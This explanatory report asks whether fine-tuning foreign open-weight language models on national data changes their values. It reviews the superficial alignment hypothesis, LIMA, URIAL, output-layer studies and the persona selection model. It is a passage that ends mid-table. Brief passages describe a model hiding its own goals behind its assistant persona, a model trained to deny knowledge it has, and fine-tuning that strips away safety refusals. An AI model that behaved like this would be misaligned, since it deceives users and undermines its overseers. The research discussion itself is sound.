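# The superficial alignment hypothesis and the cultural values of nationally fine-tuned language models

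## What does the superficial alignment hypothesis claim, and why does it matter for national language models?

A national language model is a large language model (a program that learns to write by predicting text) that a country's own companies or institutions adapt to its language and culture. Many of these projects start with an open-weight model, often American or Chinese, whose developer publishes its numerical parameters for anyone to download. They train it further on local text and local examples of questions and answers, and some hope that it will then answer questions about divorce, religion or the duties of children roughly as their own people would. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a language model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in the first and largest stage of training, and later training mostly teaches it how to present them. If the same holds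 for values, a team in Jakarta or Kyiv can change a foreign model's style much more easily than its values.

GoTo, the Indonesian company behind the ride-hailing app Gojek, released a model of this sort in October 2026. Yeo (2026), in *GoTo makes its Indonesian-language AI available to the public*, reported that the company further trained Google's open model Gemma 3 for five days on 64 graphics processors, using about 65 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. Some 40 billion tokens were Indonesian, 16 billion were English, and about 10 billion were Javanese, Sundanese, Balinese and Batak. GoTo then spent three days training the model on instruction data that it had developed with local universities. The company wanted the model to understand local languages and cultural context better and to sound more natural to Indonesian users, but a model could do both and still give advice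 about a marriage that doesn't reflect Indonesian values.

The Ukrainian government's aims are closer to values. Its national model, Siaivo, also starts from Gemma, and Digital State UA's *Ukraine Moves Toward a Sovereign AI Model* lists cultural references and historical sources among the things the developers want to include. The telecom company Kyivstar builds and pays for the model while the digital ministry prepares data and an ethical framework, according to Економічна правда's *"Сяйво" не зійшло за графіком. Як Україна створює національний ШІ*, a June 2026 article on the project's delays. The plan never included training a model from scratch. InternetUA's *Від "Дії" до "Мрії"* (2026) reported that a committee of more than 70 experts judges the model on linguistic, technical, cultural-historical and ethical-legal grounds, and that the ministry plans to open it to the public in January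 2027. *Siaivo*, a page by Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, links to a 2025 interview with the minister headlined "Ukraine's LLM will definitely know whose Crimea it is". Despite the word "know", the ministry wants the model to take a position.

Researchers often call such systems "sovereign" models, a term without a settled definition. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign*, use it for models that mainly domestic institutions develop, with training data chosen to reflect the country's languages, culture and values, and that their makers present as national alternatives to the dominant English-centred ones. A foreign base does not disqualify a model. The team counts Thailand's Typhoon and AI Sweden's Nordic model as clear cases, though both derive from Llama 3 by the American company Meta. (It also found that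 sovereign models do not always serve their local users as well as their promoters claim.)

A national team choosing a base model in December 2026 can pick one from the United States (Gemma, Llama or Beam), China (Alibaba's Qwen or Z.AI's GLM-5.2), Switzerland (the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus*) or the European consortium OpenEuroLLM. The start-up Reflection unveiled Beam in October, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia-backed startup Reflection unveils open-weight AI model said to rival China offerings* (2026). A developer's nationality is a poor guide to the text a model was trained on. OpenEuroLLM's first model, Prelude 9B, covers 35 languages, but English, mathematics and code make up about 80 percent of its training mix, according to Faisal's *Europe's OpenEuroLLM Releases Prelude 9B, Its First Fully Open AI Model* (2026).

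### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining. The developer runs trillions of tokens of text through the model, and at every position the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters so that the token that really came next becomes slightly more probable. Formally, it lowers the loss

−Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

where x_t is the token at position t and the sum runs over the whole text. Nothing in this formula marks a sentence as true or decent. A model that predicts sermons, party programmes and forum quarrels well has had to learn how each kind of writer goes on, opinions included. The product is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions, because a question in its training text might precede an answer, a joke or ten more questions.

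Continued pretraining applies the same loss to new text, in this case text from the country or region. The amounts are large, but small compared with the original training data. For one version of SEA-LION, Singapore's family of models for Southeast Asia, the developers took a Qwen model that Alibaba had trained on 36 trillion tokens and trained it on another 100 billion in the region's languages, equal to about 0.3 percent of the original amount, according to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). A model that continues training only on local text tends to lose abilities it had. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*, an account of another SEA-LION version, describes two ways to address this. One is to balance the new data with the kind of text the model first learned from, and the other is model merging, which combines the weights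 of a specialised model with those of the base. The team also found that Indonesian text the model had probably never seen helped more than text it had already seen.

Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training. This usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts, pair each with the response they want, and train the model to predict that response token by token. The loss is the same as in pretraining, though developers commonly compute it only over the response. The model learns whatever the responses have in common, which certainly includes their length, language and politeness, and may include their opinions.

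Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, making the better response more probable relative to the worse one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns directly from the pairs, while proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method, usually relies on a second model that has learned from such comparisons to score responses. Google DeepMind explains that the Singapore team produced some of its pairs by taking a strong response and deliberately rewriting it to be worse. In their usual forms, DPO and PPO both keep the model close to the version it started from, which for a national project already carries the effects of foreign training.

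LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, reduces the computing resources needed for any of these later stages. Developers freeze the model's weights and train a small set of added ones. For a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix W, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B and A, and the model computes with W + BA. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, developers train 65,536 parameters instead of about 16.8 million, or 0.4 percent. Training so few parameters can still change the model's behaviour substantially, because BA acts on every token that passes through the matrix.

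### Where a national project comes in

A national team that adopts foreign weights has no say over the original pretraining. It can choose only how to continue pretraining or how to do SFT and later training, and the "base" model it starts from has often already been tuned to follow instructions. For the SEA-LION version that Google DeepMind describes, the Singaporean team started from Gemma 3 27B IT, which Google had already instruction-tuned (hence "IT"). The model therefore already had habits of answering, refusing and hedging from Google when the team trained it on local text. The team then did its own SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, partly to ground the responses in local contexts.

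Other versions in the same family skip the local text. AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-8B-VL* describes a smaller model, made by giving an instruction-tuned Qwen model SFT on about 9 million instruction-text pairs. AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, a model card from May 2026, describes a newer one made using only distillation and merging. In distillation, a small model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a larger one, in this case another Qwen, assigns to each token. The instruction data covered seven Southeast Asian languages and Singapore's National Research Foundation funded the work, but the probabilities came from a Chinese company's model. If that model leans one way on a moral question in Malay or Thai, the smaller model is likely to learn the same leaning.

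If the superficial alignment hypothesis is right, the difference between these recipes matters because a national team could add much substance only through continued pretraining, which repeats on a small scale the process that gave the model its knowledge. A project that does only post-training would just change how the model uses what it learned in Google's or Alibaba's training.

### The wording of the hypothesis

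Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the hypothesis in *LIMA*, where they turned a base model into a capable assistant with only 1,000 examples. It holds that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment then shows it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people, meaning which of the many ways of writing it has already learned. "Alignment" here means roughly what this report calls post-training, and has little to do with the wider project of making AI systems safe. They infer that if alignment is largely a matter of style, a rather small set of examples should be enough for it.

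The claim that a model's knowledge comes from pretraining could be true even if fine-tuning changes more than format. A model might learn everything it knows about Islamic and Confucian ethics in pretraining, and post-training might still change which of the two it reasons from when a user asks for advice. Evidence that fine-tuning adds little knowledge therefore supports the claim about origins but leaves open whether fine-tuning changes only format.

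Nor are the terms exact. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, complain that nobody had properly defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "subdistribution of formats", and that supporters had been defending the hypothesis with quite different arguments. Some pointed to how few examples a model needs, others to how few parameters have to change, and others again to how much a good prompt can do with no training at all. The paper brings these under one measure. A task T consists of a range of inputs, their probabilities and a rule for scoring outputs. Its complexity, given a model with weights θ, is the length of the shortest program that uses the model and reaches a score of at least δ:

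C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }.

A fine-tuning set, a LoRA adapter and a prompt all count as parts of such programs, so one can compare their lengths in bits. The hypothesis is then that many useful tasks are complex without the model and simple with it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, and found that programs of about 151 kilobytes, the size of a single image, could bring models to strong performance on some of these tasks. They set no threshold for how short a program must be to count as "superficial", and see no principled way of choosing one.

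This makes the hypothesis much clearer as a claim about abilities, but it helps less with values. School mathematics problems have correct answers, whereas answers to value questions would have to be scored by something like their closeness to the answers Indonesians give in a survey. If a short program achieved a close match, that would show that the model needed little new information to give those answers, but not how deeply it had changed. For example, a one-line instruction to answer as an Indonesian is also a short program, and it stops working when someone deletes the line.

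### From formats to values

The original definition concerns formats and does not mention values. The closest Zhou and colleagues come to addressing values is in 13 training prompts with toxic or malevolent content, for which they wrote partial or full refusals. Anyone who cites the hypothesis to argue that a national model will necessarily keep its foreign values is extending it and needs separate evidence.

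Part of the difficulty is that values don't fit entirely on either side of the original division between knowledge and format. A model can know that opinion on divorce differs between Indonesia and Sweden, and can report this without favouring either country. Its value default is the stance it takes when the prompt names no country or character, for example when an unhappy spouse asks for advice. This default is not knowledge, and it is hardly a format either. The most natural way to bring it under the hypothesis is to use the idea of a persona, a character with traits, values and a style that a model can simulate because it learned to predict text by such people. Pretraining on much of the world's writing would supply many personas, and post-training would determine which one the model simulates when the prompt doesn't request one.

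On this selection account, local fine-tuning can change which persona the model adopts by default, but it does not change each persona's values. On a rewriting account, fine-tuning changes the values themselves, and the change holds across personas and prompts. On a format-bound account, the model gives new answers only in the format it was trained on, such as multiple-choice surveys, and answers as before in conversation.

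What a country gets for its money depends on which of these is true. If fine-tuning selects only formats, as under the strict wording, the country gets a model with default values it did not choose. An Indonesian model would write fluent Indonesian and use the right forms of address, but give the same advice it would give an American user. If fine-tuning selects a persona, the country does better, but that persona depends on how the pretraining text portrays Indonesians, and the text may include little that Indonesians wrote for each other. Chae and colleagues put the English share of the training data for Llama 3 and OpenAI's older GPT-3 at roughly 92 to 95 percent. The model would also keep its other personas, so one with Siaivo's training might give Kyiv's answer on Crimea by default and Moscow's when a prompt called up a different speaker.

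If fine-tuning rewrites values, a country gives up little control over its model's values by starting from a foreign base model. It may still want its own base model for other reasons, such as the Ukrainian government's stated aims of control over data and freedom from foreign infrastructure. But pretraining a model from scratch is expensive. OpenEuroLLM used 1,024 processors and about 10 trillion tokens to make a model a third the size of GoTo's, while GoTo did its further pretraining in five days on 64 processors. A government that wants local values in its model, and believes that fine-tuning cannot put them there, faces the higher cost of pretraining its own.

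## What did the small-data experiments show?

The hypothesis first gained support in 2023, when Zhou and colleagues trained the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMa, the first of Meta's Llama models, on 1,000 prompt-response pairs, or about 750,000 tokens. They used SFT without preference optimisation. Other developers were then training assistants on tens of thousands to millions of examples. If 1,000 examples could produce nearly as good an assistant, the base model must already have had most of what makes an assistant useful.

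The team wanted widely varied prompts and responses that all sounded like one helpful assistant. Three quarters of the examples came from the web: 400 from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, and 150 from a Reddit forum where people write stories on request. The team took only top Stack Exchange answers that scored at least 10 and were 1,200 to 4,096 characters long. It excluded first-person answers for reasons of style, but this will also have removed answers that people gave openly as their own opinion. The researchers wrote another 200 examples themselves and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks.

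They called the resulting model LIMA. Crowd workers then compared its responses to 300 new prompts with those of other models, choosing the better response in each pair or saying that neither was better. They judged LIMA's response at least as good as that of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 43 percent of cases, Anthropic's Claude in 46 percent and Google's Bard in 58 percent. Against DaVinci003, an older OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the figure was 65 percent. These figures count ties in LIMA's favour, so the workers preferred GPT-4's response in the other 57 percent of cases. LIMA also tended to beat a model that the team had trained from the same base on 52,000 examples.

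Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller LLaMa on up to sixteen times as many Stack Exchange examples, but the scores that ChatGPT gave its responses did not improve. Filtering the examples for quality raised the scores by half a point on a six-point scale. They also tested LIMA, which had seen no dialogues in its fine-tuning, in ten live conversations, and it failed in 15 of 42 turns. After they added 30 dialogues to the training set, it failed in 1 of 46. Thirty dialogues can hardly teach a model how conversation works, and they concluded that LIMA had learned this in pretraining.

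### Comparing a tuned model with its base

LIMA's success is indirect evidence, because a preference for one response over another doesn't show what the training changed. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined that change directly. They had a tuned model answer a question, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and noted where it ranked the tuned model's choice among likely next tokens. They called a position "unshifted" if the base model ranked that token first, "marginal" if second or third, and "shifted" if lower.

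Across 1,000 questions, 77.7 percent of the tokens in Llama 2 7B Chat's answers were unshifted, meaning they were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2 percent were among the base model's top three. Two other pairs of models gave similar results. The shifted tokens were mostly words like "However", "Here", "Thank", "Remember" and "sorry", while the facts in an answer usually sat at unshifted positions. In one answer about a dog breed, the base model would also have chosen "Chihuahua" and the animal's weight. The two models differed most in the first few tokens and less as the answer went on.

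Counting shifted tokens understates the effect of tuning. At each position, the base model continues text the tuned model has already written, so a few early words can determine the rest of the answer. Once an answer opens with "sorry" or "I cannot", the base model will readily complete the refusal, and nearly all of it counts as unshifted. In advice about a divorce, the only shifted token might be the "not" in "you should not". Lin and colleagues also count safety disclaimers as stylistic tokens, although whether to help someone do harm is about the clearest moral choice in a chatbot's answers.

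### A prompt in place of training

If tuning changes so few tokens, a good prompt might produce the same changes. Lin and colleagues wrote a 1,011-token prompt called URIAL, which consists of general instructions and three sample questions with polished answers. The answers start warmly, list their points and end with a summary. One question asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the sample answer comforts the user, explains what is wrong with the idea and suggests something better. The prompt therefore supplied a moral example as well as a style.

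GPT-4 scored the responses from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored them for safety. With no examples in its prompt, the base Llama 2 7B averaged 2.90. The URIAL prompt raised this to 4.33, just below the chat version's 4.47. The two stronger base models, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B, scored higher with the prompt than their official tuned versions did. The safety score of the base Llama 2 7B rose from 1.57 to 4.29 with three examples and to 4.97 with eight, compared with 5.00 for the chat version.

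*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with more base models. It used MT-Bench, a common test in which a user asks a question and then a follow-up, and a model grades the replies from 1 to 10. URIAL came close on two of the older models, Llama 2 70B and the first version of Mistral 7B, but fell well behind on Llama 2 7B and most newer models.

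| Base model | Test | With URIAL | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | six aspects, 1–5 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | six aspects, 1–5 | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | six aspects, 1–5 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Llama 2 7B | MT-Bench, 1–10 | 4.83 | 6.53 |
| Llama 2 70B | MT-Bench, 1–10 | 7.11 | 7.20 |
| Llama 3 70B | MT-Bench, 1–10 | 6.40 | 8.74 |
| GPT-4 | MT-Bench, 1–10 | 6.50 | 8.99 |

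Much of the gap came from the follow-up questions, of which URIAL contains no examples. Zhao and colleagues also found that the prompt helped less than had been thought. With Lin and colleagues' sampling settings, one Mistral base model scored 6.61 on the opening questions with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL. The examples seemed to work mainly by showing a style of answering, since sample answers without their questions helped almost as much as complete pairs. When the same high-quality examples were used for prompting and for SFT, the two methods did about equally well on opening questions, but SFT carried over clearly better to follow-ups, which the examples did not cover.

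Among studies of prompted base models, Lake, Choi and Durrett's *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) came closest to measuring opinions. They put 434 short questions on disputed matters to versions of Llama 2, sampled five answers to each, and had GPT-4 classify the answers as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The base model usually took a side, but often switched sides between attempts. The chat version mostly presented both sides, and did so consistently. Lake and colleagues think the chat version combines in one reply the views that the base model spreads over several. They could also make a base model imitate a tuned one by giving it sample answers and hints about the content. Its replies were then as similar to the tuned model's as the tuned model's were to each other.

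The imitation is weaker evidence about opinions than about style, because a hint about content can reveal the stance of the answer. The sorting of answers bears more directly on values, because it distinguishes taking sides from declining to. A government may care a great deal about which of these a model does, for instance on a territorial dispute. Post-training changed that default, although a short prompt also made the base model's stances more consistent.

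### Style levels off, accuracy does not

Most of this evidence comes from judges who rated how well an assistant had answered. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, preferred tasks with answers that one can check. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on school mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that require several steps, and increased the training data from 100 examples to as many as 10,000. Performance P rose with the number of examples D roughly as

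P = a · D^(1/b).

For Llama 3 8B on mathematics, the estimates were 19.47 for a and 7.66 for b. These values give about 36 percent correct after 100 examples, 48 percent after 1,000, and 62 percent after the full 7,500. Accuracy rises more slowly as examples are added, but it keeps rising past 1,000. For coding, b was about 23, so ten times as much data raised the score by only about a tenth. The gain was about as small for instruction following when the models were trained on ordinary assistant dialogues. Zhou and colleagues tested general assistance, and could easily have mistaken such a slow rise for a plateau.

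To find out what the models learned from the extra data, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting mistakes levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic mistakes kept falling up to the full training set. A survey question about the duties of children has a format but involves no arithmetic, so it isn't obvious whether the effect of cultural training data would level off early or keep growing with more examples.

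The small-data experiments also showed that style can badly mislead a model used as a judge. One experiment compared two copies of Llama 3 8B, one trained on the LIMA examples and the other on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7 percent of the test problems, and the mathematics copy solved 46.5 percent. Yet GPT-4o, using the judging prompt from the LIMA study, preferred the LIMA copy's response 84.4 percent of the time and the mathematics copy's less than 1 percent of the time. The judge did favour the more accurate model on multi-step questions, so such comparisons have some value, but a high preference score for a small-data model may only mean that it sounds like an assistant.

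Raghavendra and colleagues' last experiment tested the hypothesis's claim that knowledge comes from pretraining. They fine-tuned a model on 100 news events that happened after its pretraining data ended. Its accuracy on direct questions about the events rose from 8 to 65 percent. On questions that required using a new fact in a further step, accuracy rose only from 12 to 37 percent, but a model first trained on multi-step reasoning reached 55 percent. Fine-tuning can therefore add facts, and earlier post-training affects how well a model uses them. The researchers call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

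### What the output layer can learn

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to work out how much of post-training is superficial. A language model passes its input x through many layers, which produce a list of numbers f(x) that sums up the text so far. A final matrix W then turns this list into a score for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues froze all the layers of the base model and trained only an addition to the final matrix, so that the scores became

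(W + ΔW) · f(x).

Chen and colleagues trained ΔW by distillation from the tuned version, on about 3,100 questions. Because the layers below did not change, training could only alter how the new model selected words from what the base model already computed. They define superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain this way. The table gives their results for the two sizes of Llama 2 they tested, 7B and then 13B.

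| Measure | Base model | With new output layer | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, correct | 4%, 7% | 14%, 23% | 23%, 32% |
| Answers both true and informative | 34%, 23% | 66%, 55% | 68%, 71% |
| Harmful requests that drew the worst rating | 66%, 80% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Toxicity score | 0.77, 0.85 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The new output layer gave the models all the safety of the tuned versions, but on average only 58 percent of their gain in mathematics and 78 percent of their gain in truthfulness. With a Mistral model, it gave only about a quarter of the gain in mathematics. In one problem about a bakery order, the base model with the new layer set out the steps neatly, as the tuned version did, but then added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694.

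Safety was the closest thing to a value in these tests, and it was the easiest to change. It was also easy to lose and restore. After further fine-tuning, the chat version of Llama 2 7B gave the worst kind of response to 96 percent of harmful requests, and a similar small add-on to its output brought this down to 8 percent. Other values may not be as easy to change. Refusals are much alike, and the base model's layers evidently already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, so the output layer only has to attach a stock reply to the harmful ones. A request for advice on whether to move in with an ageing parent has no stock reply. Training on a small dataset can also make a model less safe. The LIMA examples include a few refusals, yet when Chen and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on them, the share of harmful requests that drew the worst rating rose from 66 to 84 percent.

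*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) made a similar comparison between what a model represents internally and what it answers. It tested six open-weight base models and their tuned versions on judging whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal state, told the two kinds of text apart well. The models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. Post-training made the answers slightly worse on average. On another task, judging whether statements containing a negation were true, post-training corrected answers that several base models had got wrong, although probes could already recover the truth from every model's internal state.

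Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a fine-tuning set. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed on chat messages, while probe results on the texts changed little. A small dataset can therefore determine how a model uses information it already has, and the learned behaviour can carry over to texts where it is wrong. In the two models whose training Laubrock could follow stage by stage, the change happened during SFT and depended on weights in the early layers. Post-training can therefore affect layers well before the output layer even when it leaves the model's knowledge intact.

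### Measuring adaptation in bits

The task complexity of Vergara-Browne and colleagues puts 1,000 examples, a three-example prompt and a new output layer on one scale, the length of a program. For a program that has no language model to draw on, the complexity of a task T at score δ is

C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P) ≥ δ }.

For 90 percent on school mathematics, such a program would have to contain everything it needs to understand English, plan a solution and calculate, so it would presumably be very long. Letting the program use a model's weights θ, without counting them towards its length, gives C(T_δ | θ), the quantity introduced earlier. The difference is the information that the model holds about the task:

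I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ).

If the shortest program were ten gigabytes without the model and one megabyte with it, the model would be supplying nearly all the information needed.

No algorithm can compute either complexity in general, but any working program sets an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built programs containing a prompt, a LoRA adapter, or training examples for fine-tuning the model before it answers. They compressed the text using the model itself. A passage to which the model assigns probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so more probable examples take fewer bits. They counted each program's code and data but not the standard software libraries.

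On school mathematics, the base models scored between 3 and 30 percent unaided. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2 percent. A program of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4 percent, and much longer programs added little. The best of the shortest programs used prompts, the best medium-length ones used small training sets, and the best of the longest used adapters.

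These results partly settle the dispute with Raghavendra and colleagues. A little information can bring a model most of the way to its best score, but the last few points may take far more. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object to Chen and colleagues that retraining the output layer gives programs that are neither short nor accurate. They also see no reason to call knowledge deep just because a single layer cannot extract it.

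Post-training greatly shortened the programs that models needed to reach their best scores. The base version of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, reached its best mathematics score of 58.4 percent only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. That is roughly the size of the model, so the program was in effect replacing all its weights. The base version of Olmo 3 7B needed about 0.6 megabytes for its best score in mathematics and 3 megabytes for instruction following. After post-training, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made hardly any difference to either model, and SmolLM3 reached 82.8 percent. On this evidence, pretraining makes a high score possible, and post-training lets a much shorter program reach it.

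The comparison makes post-training look somewhat more effective than it is, because the developers of both models had included training data for these tests. The length of the short programs also leaves out the extensive post-training they depend on. SmolLM3's developers used about 37.5 billion tokens of post-training data, or about 150 gigabytes. A national team that starts from an instruction-tuned Gemma or Qwen builds on similarly extensive post-training, and can probably use a very short program to bring out behaviour that Google or Alibaba trained for. How long a program it would need for behaviour that those companies did not train for is a separate question.

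### Eliciting what is already there

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, offer a useful way to put these findings together. Post-training elicits a capability if it makes more likely something the base model could already produce with a reasonable number of attempts, and creates one if it brings something new within reach. Much preference training rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, with a strength β. In the ideal case, the odds between two answers a and b after training depend on their odds before it, p₀, and on their rewards R:

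log [q(a)/q(b)] = log [p₀(a)/p₀(b)] + (R_a − R_b)/β.

Suppose a base model gives answer a 2 percent of the time and answer b 98 percent. Training makes a the more common answer once its advantage in reward, divided by β, exceeds log 49, or about 3.9. A modest change in the reward can therefore turn a rare answer into the usual one, which may look from outside as if the model had learned something new. An answer that the base model practically never gives would need an enormous reward to become common, and the model might never produce it during training. SFT avoids this problem because developers can write the missing answer themselves or take it from a stronger model.

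*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues for the stricter view that fine-tuning on few samples only teaches a model to format reasoning it can already do, and that no amount of post-training can bring out a capability that pretraining did not supply. The small-data experiments support the first claim fairly well. A thousand examples, or a prompt of a thousand tokens, can bring out an assistant's manner, the ability to converse, refusals of harmful requests and a good deal of school mathematics. The second claim is more doubtful, because Raghavendra and colleagues taught a model facts that could not have been in its pretraining data, and found that its reasoning kept improving until they ran out of examples.

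None of these experiments measured whose values a model expresses. Lake and colleagues recorded whether Llama 2 took a side, but did not compare its answers with the opinions of any population. The safety tests concerned harms that most societies condemn. One test prompt in the LIMA study came from a parent whose clever six-year-old found the other children at school boring. LIMA suggested play dates and lessons in social skills, and said the most important thing was to let the girl know that it is okay to be different and to help her embrace her uniqueness. Crowd workers judged whether responses like this were better than a rival model's, but the study did not test whether parents in Jakarta or Kyiv would have given the same advice.

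## What does the hypothesis predict about values?

The selection account extends the hypothesis from formats to values by treating fine-tuning as a choice among personas. A model that can continue both a bishop's sermon and a divorce lawyer's blog could still produce both views of marriage after fine-tuning, and the training would only determine which one it gives by default.

### The persona selection model

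This picture of language models has several forerunners. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) explains prompting as a kind of inference, in which a model infers the hidden concept that the examples in a prompt share and continues accordingly. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) makes a similar argument about authors, using an invented encyclopedia as an example. A third of the encyclopedia's authors believe one set of propositions, A, another third believe a different set, B, and the rest believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles, each by a single unnamed author. About a third of the articles the network then produced were consistent with an A author and a third with a B author. A simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's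 internal state with 98 percent accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for A articles, the network produced A's propositions 89 percent of the time. The network can therefore write as either an A or a B author, though no single set of beliefs describes it as a whole.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, apply the idea to finished chatbots. They work at Anthropic, and say openly that others had the idea first. In their account, users mostly deal with a character called the Assistant, whose replies the model predicts much as it would predict a character's lines in a novel. The formal statement, which also appeared on a forum as *The persona selection model*, has four parts:

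- Pretraining teaches a model a distribution over personas, including rival guesses about what an assistant is like (helpful, rude, manipulative).
- Post-training updates this distribution. An example that pairs prompt x with response y adds weight to the characters who would have answered y and takes it from those who would not.
- The result is still a distribution, so chance and the earlier conversation affect which version of the Assistant appears.
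- The best way to predict the chatbot's behaviour is to ask what the Assistant would do.

If training worked exactly like this, it would follow Bayes' rule:

p(persona | data) ∝ p(persona) × Π p(yᵢ | xᵢ, persona).

The product runs over all the training examples, so a persona that would have given most of the desired answers gains weight quickly. The model then becomes more likely to express that persona's opinions on everything the examples don't cover.

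Marks and colleagues allow for several things that this formula excludes. Post-training can teach abilities that no character in the pretraining text had, such as the syntax for calling a software tool. The Assistant can differ between conversations, and the model sometimes plays the part badly or drops it. They don't claim that the Assistant explains everything a chatbot does. They also say that post-training both elicits and refines the Assistant, and refinement can include new preferences and beliefs. One could therefore accept their whole model and still expect local fine-tuning to give the Assistant a new view of divorce. The selection account is stricter, because it holds that each persona keeps the values it had.

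*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents. A speaker may write formally at work and casually to friends, but must have consistent values. Under this definition, a persona cannot be rewritten to have different values, because it would then be a different persona. To leave open whether a persona can be rewritten, one has to identify it by something other than its values, such as the prompt that elicits it. The same paper describes the assistant as assembled from fragments of many speakers. A national model's default might therefore combine manners learned from American help desks with family ethics learned from Indonesian newspapers.

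### How much does the persona explain?

Marks and colleagues consider it an important open question whether a model has goals apart from those of the Assistant it plays. At one extreme, the model is a "shoggoth", named after a monster from horror fiction, which has its own goals and uses the Assistant only as a mask. At the other, the model resembles an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals at all. Between these is a "router", a simple mechanism that learns when to present each persona. For example, a model trained to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics could play a liar, or it could switch on that topic to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020, so that no character lies. Similarly, a national model could learn to answer questions about a territorial dispute as a patriotic speaker and everything else as the usual assistant. No single persona would then hold all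 the opinions that users see.

In one experiment that bears directly on values, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user proposes a harmless probability problem if a coin lands heads and a plan to poison a city's water if it lands tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The missing word was the user's, so post-training had given the model preferences that affected more than the Assistant's own lines. One explanation they consider is that the Assistant's traits leak into every character the model plays, which would already be a mild form of rewriting.

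Studies of models' internal states fit the selection account better. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits form early in pretraining, and adding them to the fully post-trained model still brings out those traits. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that classifiers can read emotion from the internal states of base models as accurately as from those of tuned models. Marks and colleagues cite work in which fewer than 1 percent of the internal features examined were specific to the tuned model. But these findings concern the representations from which a model builds its characters, and a model could keep its internal direction for piety while changing how a pious character answers questions about divorce.

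How well personas explain a model's behaviour may also depend on the amount of training. Marks and colleagues saw no decline in how well they explain it during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, though they think one is possible. *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety*, a forum post about artificial superintelligence, argues that reinforcement learning beyond human level will favour new circuits over those that model humans, because almost no human text shows reasoning at that level. National teams rarely train on that scale, but the developer of the instruction-tuned model they download may have done so.

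### A change of speaker or a change of mind

A short formula separates the possibilities:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(persona | prompt) × p(answer | prompt, persona).

The sum runs over all the personas the model can play. Each persona has a weight, which is the probability that the model plays it given the prompt, and an answer rate, which is the probability that it then gives the answer in question. *R²A* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026) uses the same split, with an integral instead of a sum, and points out that the split doesn't require two separate mechanisms inside the model.

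In these terms, selection changes only the weights, and rewriting changes the answer rates. On the format-bound account, either the weights or the answer rates may change, but only for prompts that resemble the training examples.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a survey asks whether divorce is justifiable, and a model has only two personas. Persona A has a weight of 0.8 and answers "justifiable" 70 percent of the time. Persona B has a weight of 0.2 and does so 20 percent of the time. The model's default is then

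0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.60.

A national team wants 30 percent, the figure for its own population. It can reach that figure by cutting A's weight to 0.2, or by keeping the weights unchanged and cutting A's rate to 32.5 percent.

| | Before | After selection | After rewriting |
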